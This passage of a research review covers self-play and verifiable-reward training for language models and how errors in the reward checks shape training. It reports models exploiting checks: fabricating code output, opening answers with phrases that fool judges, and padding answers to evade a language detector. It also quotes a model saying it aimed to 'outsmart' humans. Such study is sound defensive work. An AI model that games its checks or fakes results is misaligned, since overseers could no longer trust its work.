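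The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. The model wrote programs whose output changed from one run to the next, so even a reward based on real outputs was uninformative. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. With the filter in place, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct outputs (67% against 71%). In these experiments, the interpreter therefore mattered more for selecting tasks than for marking answers.

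### The proposer's reward and the results

Absolute Zero also trains the model to propose tasks of a useful difficulty. The model attempts each proposed task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the model always or never solves gets a reward of zero, for the same reason that such a task gives GRPO no gradient. The reward favours the hardest tasks that the model sometimes solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved in one of eight attempts gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a task solved in four of eight. An invalid proposal gets −1.

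The table gives average scores on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

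Among the Qwen coding models, the average gain grew with model size, from 5.7 to 10.2 to 13.2 points. The trained 7-billion-parameter model also scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which had been trained on 57,000 selected mathematics problems.

The gains in mathematics, of 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, are the most surprising because training used only programming tasks. They probably overstate how much mathematics the models learned. The starting models were base models with no training in answering questions, and the 14-billion-parameter one scored lower in mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the starting scores understate what the models could do. Qwen's instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scores 37.0 in mathematics, close to the 39.1 that the coding model reached through self-play. Much of the gain may therefore come from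 learning to reason step by step and state an answer, which ordinary post-training also teaches. Absolute Zero still achieved these gains without any human-written problems.

Training the model to propose tasks contributed little. Zhao and colleagues had one 7-billion-parameter model both propose and solve tasks, and when they rewarded it only for solving, its average score fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. The variety of the tasks mattered more. The average fell to 43.8 when the model no longer saw examples of its past tasks while proposing new ones, and to 43.3 when it proposed only deduction tasks.

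Llama 3.1 8B produced some unsettling reasoning during this training. In one sample, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several such cases. They do not report how often the model wrote such things before training, so the samples can't show that self-play caused them. The reward depends only on the answer and its format, which leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a method for managing such systems safely as a limitation.

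### New ability or better use of old ability

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Given 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises the rate to 50%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts barely changes.

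Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, made this comparison for Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts and the untrained ones did better with many, which is the pattern that sharpening produces. The trained models' deficit with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that self-play removed any abilities, and it found no sign that self-play added any.

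Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can never take a model beyond its base model's reasoning capacity, because training only reinforces answers the model already produces. But a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the limit applies to answers too rare to appear in a realistic number of samples. Practice on easier tasks could make some of those answers common enough for later training to reinforce. The experiments cover only two small models, so they do not rule this out.

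### Planting and repairing bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to real software. The agent receives a project's repository (its files and history) and everything needed to run the project. It plays two roles, planting bugs and repairing them. The agent isn't told where the project's tests are or how to run them.

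Suppose a repository contains the correct list function and a test that expects 4 for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The agent could change the function to search from the front, then delete that test so that the remaining ones still pass. The repairer would receive the faulty code and the deleted test, and would have to make that test pass without breaking the others.

The agent packages each bug as an artifact with five parts:

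- a patch that introduces the bug
- a patch that removes or weakens the tests that would catch it
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files
- a program that converts the test results into a standard format.

The second patch, applied in reverse, is the repairer's specification. Wei and colleagues do not have the agent describe the bug in English, because they have no reliable way to check such a description automatically.

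Automatic checks then determine whether the artifact is consistent. The tests must exist in the original repository, and enough of them must pass there. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of tests fail, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. The last check restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file was not part of the bug, and the pipeline rejects the artifact.

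These checks work because the repository's developers wrote the tests and the original code passes them, so the agent never has to work out an expected result. Before marking the repairer's patch, the pipeline restores the original test files so that the agent can't pass by editing them. It also deletes the repository's history, where the agent could otherwise look up the correct code.

When a repair fails, the pipeline can turn the resulting code into a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. It contains mistakes the agent made while trying to write working code, so it may resemble a developer's accidental errors more closely than a deliberate deletion does. The pipeline stops after one such step, since another would tend to produce bugs like those it already has.

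Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. This raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 more complex tasks. Throughout training, it also scored higher than a baseline that used the same repositories and settings but received bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Both benchmarks state their tasks in English, a format that the self-play agent never saw in this training, so it had less direct practice for them than the baseline did.

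The instructions for planting bugs affected how much the repairer learned. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the agent tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the repairer learned least from these. Telling the agent to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the repairer then had to work out how the project fitted together. Mixing these removals with bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best. People devised these strategies, and the last one also used the project's real development history, so the agent did not create the curriculum entirely by itself.

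### How difficult the tasks should be

Self-play SWE-RL adapts Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer. If the repairer fixes a share s of its attempts at a valid bug, the reward for planting it is

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \end{cases}$$

| Proposed task | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 0 | −0.8 |
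| Solved 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Solved 75% of the time | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Always solved | 0 | −0.8 |
| Invalid | −1 | −1 |

For valid tasks, the Self-play SWE-RL reward is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. This rescaling doesn't change the advantages that a rule such as GRPO computes within a group of valid tasks, even though the newer reward looks much harsher on easy ones. The two rewards treat invalid tasks differently. In Self-play SWE-RL, an invalid bug scores only 0.2 less than a valid one that no attempt fixes, whereas in Absolute Zero the difference is a full point.

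Both formulas seem to push the proposer towards tasks that are almost impossible. Random variation prevents this, because the proposer's reward depends on a small number of attempts. If the repairer has a probability p of fixing a bug, and makes eight attempts, the average reward on Absolute Zero's scale is

$$R(p) = (1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The second term is the probability that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets nothing. With p at 5%, that happens 66% of the time, and the average reward is only 0.29. The formula peaks at 0.65, when p is about 26%. Wei and colleagues put the best target for p at around 20%, where the average reward is almost as high.

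These difficulty rewards have made little difference in practice. Wei and colleagues got almost as good results when they rewarded every valid bug equally. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the agent too little information about what makes a bug hard. When Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's reward to favour tasks that the model solves half the time, final accuracy fell by 2%. The proposer may not need a difficulty reward to keep up with the solver, because they share parameters and so change together. Wei and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than continuing to generate new ones.

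A proposer that became very good at earning the reward could stop the solver from learning. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the proposer sets only long multiplication problems and makes the numbers longer whenever the solver improves, which restores the ideal success rate. A proposer with enough control over the code could also make success depend on chance instead of skill. In chess or Go, beating a stronger opponent requires playing better, so prolonged self-play improves both sides. Here, the proposer can earn its reward without the solver becoming more skilled. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far the proposer departs from its original instructions and basing its tasks on large amounts of varied real code.

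### Formal verification instead of tests

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces tests with proofs. The proposer writes a formal specification for a program in the language Rust, and the solver writes the program and any proof steps it needs. A tool called Verus accepts the program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. The specification itself may still be too weak to be interesting.

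Verus can fail to complete the proof of a correct program and reject it, so Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on accepted programs, rather than also penalising rejected ones. They did not train the proposer. They prompted it with earlier specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible by how often the current solver succeeded, and asked for a new one at a chosen level.

The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved in one attempt on Verus versions of two standard benchmarks. Training began with 274 specifications from human-written problems.

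| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on verified solutions to the original specifications | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Adding self-written specifications | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Adding self-written specifications, without verifying solutions | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Without verification, the extra specifications barely helped on MBPP and lowered the HumanEval score. Removing the difficulty labels had a much smaller effect, reducing the average across nine scores from 43.3 to 40.9. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely, as the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at tasks meant to be easy and 36% at tasks meant to be hard. Always using the same examples in the prompt lowered the average more, to 38.7, because the proposer repeated itself more often.

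Wilf and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.6 times. That figure comes from a separate experiment in which the model trained on the benchmark's own specifications, but not their solutions. It scored 36.8% on MBPP, compared with 3.8% for training without new specifications. Prompting alone scored 6.5%, which is better than training without new specifications, so the improvement over prompting is 5.7 times.

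### Adding a frozen teacher

A valid task can still provide no training signal if every attempt fails. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, measured how often this happens when a model repairs bugs planted in real repositories. Of 63 groups of four attempts, 47 failed completely and 3 succeeded completely. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it could learn nothing from these 50 groups, or 79.4% of the total.

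A second model, which did not change during training, solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts. SWE-growth uses this teacher to show the student repairs that it can't yet find:

1. One model plants bugs, and tests confirm that each bug breaks the code as intended.
2. The student and the teacher each try to repair every bug four times.
3. If the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's successful repairs.
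4. The student tries again. GRPO then uses the tasks on which it sometimes succeeds but does worse than the teacher.
5. The bug-planting model earns a reward for each task that the student can use in step 3 or 4.

The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, and the teacher was the stronger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, which did not appear in training.

| Training method | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
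|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play with a teacher, without SWE-growth's task selection | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| Imitating the teacher, without self-play | 30.8 | 9.8 |

Self-play without a teacher, which follows the method of Wei and colleagues, gained only 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro here, compared with 7.8 in their own experiment. The gain could be smaller because this student had already gone through full post-training, or because it started from only 101 real issues.

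Part of SWE-growth's 4.0-point gain is distillation. The teacher scores 38.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, and the student was first trained on attempts by another model, Kimi K3. To test whether the student was only copying, Liang and colleagues left out that first round and compared the teacher, the untrained student and the trained student on 688 tasks. The trained student solved 20 tasks that neither of the others did. Some of these were probably luck, because individual results varied a lot. On a slightly larger set, the trained student solved 65 tasks that the untrained student had failed, but failed 44 that the untrained student had solved.

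A test with a weaker teacher separates the method from distillation more clearly. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 192 of the 688 tasks, while the student solved 195 before training with it and 208 afterward. A teacher that is no better overall can evidently still help if it succeeds on different tasks. The improvement levelled off after several rounds in every version. Starting from 1,000 issues instead of 101 raised the final SWE-Bench Pro score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and the TerminalBench score fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

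### What a model can learn from an interpreter alone

Wei and colleagues justify their use of real repositories with a thought experiment about Absolute Zero. A person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, but not the much larger body of knowledge in real software, because it doesn't follow from the rules of the language. By the same reasoning, a model that practises with only an interpreter can't learn anything that isn't already in the model or the interpreter.

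This is clearly true of some knowledge, such as the names of functions in an unfamiliar library, which a model cannot learn by practicing plain Python. But a model does not already know everything that follows from the rules it has. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and set itself the task of recovering them from the product. The product determines the answer, but finding the primes takes far more work than checking them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from little more than the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such cases, arguing that a learner with limited computing power can extract useful structure from a process that adds no information in the classical sense.

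Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, accept that a closed system can improve in this way, but expect it to level off because its tasks eventually become too easy to teach the model anything or too hard for it to learn from. They recommend that the model keep looking for new outside material as its abilities grow. Some evidence supports this view. According to a review in *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero, a self-play method that uses no outside data, stopped improving after a few rounds, while PasoDoble, which draws on a knowledge base, kept improving past that point. The two methods differ in other ways, so the knowledge base may not be the whole explanation.

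A model with access to outside material may still fail to absorb it. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can internalise new knowledge, such as the documentation of a programming interface. Absolute Zero scored 0, but the same base model scored 22.5% when it wrote its own questions and tests from the documentation and learned from them by supervised fine-tuning. The self-written material was therefore good enough to learn from, and *SE-Bench* attributes the failure to reinforcement learning. This fits the sharpening account, since a model can't be rewarded for a fact it never produces.

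Starting from real code does not keep the tasks realistic either. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model plant bugs in correct, human-written programs and then repair them. It got steadily better at repairing its own bugs, but on bugs that people had written or edited, it improved at first and then got worse. Tests can confirm that a change breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make it, and the model drifted towards difficult but unnatural bugs.

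Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs from people and from models that were trying to write working code. They rewarded the model for planting bugs similar to these and mixed the reference bugs into its repair practice. The average repair rate was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary self-play. The gain was about 11 points on models' bugs and 3.4 on bugs that people had written or edited. The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, which gave the method an advantage over ordinary self-play. The method also did better than a version that practised on the same reference bugs but did not train the bug-planting role, so extra practice alone does not explain the result.

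## How errors in the checks affect training

Checkers decide which answers earn a reward, and most of those described so far sometimes make mistakes. A checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. The harm to training depends partly on how often these errors occur, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### How much of the signal survives

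Let p be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and n the share of right answers that it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a right answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong one earns p. The difference is

$$J = 1 - p - n$$

Youden's index, J, is the rate at which a checker passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones, so a perfect checker has a J of 1. (It is unrelated to J(f), the average score in the formula for the generation-verification gap.) GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any reward that right and wrong answers earn equally and leaves only the average difference between them, J.

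Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the two error rates separately. Gupta and Joshi credit them with measuring the two MATH-500 checkers compared earlier. The rule-based checker had p = 0 and n = 0.104, so J = 0.896. The model judge had p = 0.336 and n = 0.162, so J = 0.502 and about half of the signal was lost.

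Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Let w be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. In their simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, w changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Errors that leave J positive should therefore slow training without changing where it ends, which is what the paper's title refers to.

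All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on its wording, format or length.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at chosen rates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

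| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, training switches from improving the policy to degrading it at the point where the checker is no better than chance. The policy still improves somewhat when the checker rejects 70% of correct programs, but it loses almost all its ability when the checker is slightly worse than chance.

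In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives hurt training more than false negatives do. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains part of this. When few programs are right and the checker accepts no wrong ones, rewards are rare and each one has a large effect on the update. When the checker accepts 70% of wrong programs, most programs earn a reward and each one has little effect. By the same formula, false negatives should become the more harmful error once the policy is right more than half the time.

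The claim that random errors never change the endpoint is less well supported. The runs stopped long before accuracy levelled off, and Rad and colleagues show that a penalty for drifting from a reference model makes training settle at a level that depends on J. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, in experiments with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, sampling many more answers per prompt did not recover the accuracy lost to injected errors.

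Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the study flipped only 30%, a J of 0.4.

### Errors the policy can learn to cause

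Real checkers rarely err at random. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based checker rejected correct mathematics answers most often because of differences in language, formatting and notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that such errors cluster in particular categories of answer, which an overall error rate does not show.

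An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the task or the answer. A systematic error is exploitable if it is a false positive and the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random and systematic errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps and measured its true accuracy on 500 new questions.

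| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
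| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although they lowered OLMo's score by up to 13.5 points within the 500 steps of training. Rejecting a particular format did little harm because the models stopped using it. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

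The two keywords had very different effects because each came with its own style of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct reasoning. Accuracy stopped rising once nearly every answer earned the reward, because GRPO then had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Models that learned to write "python" produced code, which they could not run, and made up its output.

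Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a feature t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the feature, and A*_i is the advantage that answer i would receive from a perfect checker. Suppose a perfect checker would give four answers rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, for advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The conditional advantage is then +1 for "Certainly" if it appears only in the first and last answers, and −1 for "python" if it appears only in the second.

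Features with a positive value tended to produce a plateau. Features with a negative value produced a collapse if they were common at the start, and otherwise faded away. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same negative value, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" left the model with a true reward of 0.02, because the model repeated the prompt instead of answering, while rewarding "let me verify" left it at 0.89.

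J could not have predicted any of these collapses. A checker that accepts every right answer has n = 0, so J cannot fall below zero. J also starts close to 1, because few wrong answers contain the keyword at that point. Accuracy still falls because an answer in the "python" style always earns a reward of 1, while an ordinary answer earns it only if it is right.

A check that makes fewer errors can produce worse models. Egashira and colleagues compared accepting near misses on both sides of the correct number with accepting them on only one side. The one-sided check had half as many false positives, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

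Models do not always exploit an error in the checker. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not adopt the word. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote the word during training and learned normally.

### Naturally leaky tests

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang studied errors already present in a real test suite. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems, setting the reward with either MBPP's original tests, which let some wrong programs pass, or the stricter tests added in its expanded edition. The two versions were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each one five times, for 400 steps per run.

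The model trained with the leaky tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the model trained with the stricter tests. On 292 new problems, graded by the stricter tests, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval for the gap from −0.42 to 0.74. The extra reward therefore did not reflect greater ability, though training with the leaky tests did not greatly reduce the model's ability either.

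That result bounds the harm somewhat loosely, because training added only about 2 to 3 points on the new MBPP problems in either version, so there was little gain to lose. Zhang had set the acceptable loss in advance at 1.5 points, more than half of that gain. On the 47 new problems whose original tests were leaky, the model trained on leaky tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other model, but five problems accounted for 60% of the difference, and the pattern did not replicate cleanly in two other model families.

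The policy did not learn to exploit the leaks in the checks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow during training. On the problem whose checks let through the most wrong programs, the 55 programs confirmed to be wrong were all different. Untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the problems that Zhang checked. The leaks were still large enough to matter, since in 11.9% of groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the stricter tests.

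These results are compatible with the arithmetic study. In that study, writing "python" earned the reward on every question, so training kept reinforcing it. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a particular mistake in a particular function, which doesn't help on the next problem. A wrong program also has to be nearly right to pass the original tests, so the rewarded behaviour still resembles programming. Model size and training length may matter too, since a stronger policy might find a habit that works across many weak test suites. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

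### Training against a model judge

A model judge can have weaknesses that a policy can exploit on every question, like the keyword. Gupta and Joshi review several training runs in which this happened. In one, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", one of the openings that fool such judges. In another experiment, with a judge that answered only yes or no, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the habit was established within about 170 steps.

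A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how well a policy will train against it. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But some reward models that had resisted deliberate attacks still failed when a policy trained against them.

### Rewards from the model's own agreement

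Some methods use no separate judge. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the policy answers a question many times and the most common answer becomes the label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The questions can come from the test itself, because the method doesn't use the answer key.

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, if the right answer is 70 and ten attempts give 12 three times, 70 once and six other numbers once each, the most common answer, 12, becomes the label. The three answers of 12 wrongly earn 1 and the answer of 70 wrongly earns 0, but the other six correctly earn 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct. The model's real answers were even more scattered, with the most common one making up just 16.6%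 of the total. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found the same pattern with a different method, where 16.6% of labels and 71.7% of rewards on AIME 2024 were correct.

However, reward accuracy overstates how well the method works. The policy began with about 13% of its answers right, so a checker that rejected everything would have been about 87% accurate and given it nothing to learn from. J explains the effect on training better. On questions with a correct label, J is 1. On questions with a wrong label, every right answer earns 0, so n = 1 and J = −p. All of the incorrect rewards fall on these questions, but they affect only about one answer in eight, so J is just slightly below zero. Training therefore strongly favors right answers on the 37% of questions with correct labels and weakly favors wrong answers on the rest.

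TTRL, which uses a model's most common answer to each question as the label, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, this came close to training on the real answers. Some of the gain may have little to do with the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about whether memorised test questions explain this. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards, so TTRL's improvement of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 is better evidence that majority labels can teach a model something.

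### Why longer training collapses

The favourable arithmetic depends on wrong answers staying scattered, and training gathers them together. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how quickly this can happen. If the majority answer has probability m, the best response to one round of rewards raises it to

$$m' = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

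where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 30% rises to 54%, 76% and 90% in three rounds. Real training steps move only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. On a question with a wrong majority, p rises towards 1 and J falls towards −1.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong from those on which a different answer wins the vote by chance because the sample is small. Drawing more samples helps only in the second case. Similarly, writing more verification functions in AutoIF does not correct a misreading of the instruction that all the functions share.

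He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as or better than training with correct rewards, but then the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning only delayed the decline, and training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, some leading to very short answers and others to repetitive ones.

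*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a larger model after 400 to 600 training steps. By the end, the model answered almost every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This strategy is optimal because identical answers always agree, and like "python", it earns the reward everywhere.

Average accuracy can hide the early damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward is reliable only while the majority answer is correct. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, though their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

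Results are better when the set of questions is small. He et al. found that training on small sets avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. Some of the benefit carries over to other questions. They trained a model separately on six problems. On each one, the answer that earned the highest reward was usually wrong, but the model still learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed.

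### Adding proofs and tools

He et al. see more promise in rewards from external tools, such as compilers and proof checkers, because these tools do not become less reliable as the model changes. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote only nominates an answer. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of that answer, the method rewards the responses that agree with it. If the result is inconclusive, the method discards the majority vote and gives the group substitute rewards that average zero, so that an unproved consensus does not reinforce itself.

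Gupta and Joshi report that training with this formal check matched training with the real answers on three models. One model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with the check and 35.56 with the real answers. Because a model writes the formal statements, the check makes mistakes, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. This outside check evidently still helped because its errors did not simply follow the majority answer.

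Other studies in the review had similar results. One used a tool to check answers and gave the confirmed ones extra votes. Only 25% to 39% of the confirmed answers were right, but the weighted vote beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool failed to confirm made the results worse, so a weak check was useful for weighting answers but not for filtering them.

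### What this means for self-written checks

If the reward depended only on GPT-4o's faulty test for the list function, correct programs would fail and programs based on the same misreading would pass. Both p and n would then be 1 and J would be −1, so training would favour the wrong programs.

Averaging J over many problems can hide the ones on which the policy learns the wrong program. If J is −1 on one such problem and 0.9 on nine others, the average is 0.71, which would suggest that the checker only slows learning.

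Errors of this kind seem harder to average out than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the correct answers lowered scores across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8 points.

The type of error also matters. AutoIF's off-by-one function leaves the policy little to exploit. But a function that measures only length accepts any short reply to any question, so training with it is closer to the keyword experiment than to Zhang's.

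Self-written checks can also change as the policy learns. MBPP's tests kept the same holes throughout training, but when a model writes both programs and tests, the two may agree more often without the programs becoming more accurate. The selector drift in ZeroCoder is one sign of this. Freezing the checker does not reliably fix the problem. In one study in the review, a policy learned to exploit a frozen copy of a confidence-based scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted the full 150 steps. Longer runs elsewhere also collapsed with a changing scorer.

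### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows both error rates, they can replace the reward r with (r − p)/J, which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For the MATH-500 judge, a pass would become 1.32 and a failure −0.67. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards are flipped, then corrects the bias in a similar way. Dividing by J magnifies chance variation when J is small. GRPO's scaling would also cancel the correction unless the developer applies the correction after that scaling.

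Another correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had planted format errors, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. It failed on wrong labels that came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

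Estimating p and n separately is useful even without a correction, because overall accuracy depends on both of them and on how difficult the questions are. The estimates should use the current policy's answers and cover each kind of task as well as the whole set.

### Auditing the checks and using trusted labels

Zhang shows that an audit can take little compute. Sixteen programs per problem, sampled before training, predicted fairly well which problems would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed a stricter set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives. But the audit needed the stricter tests for comparison, and a self-generated problem does not have them.

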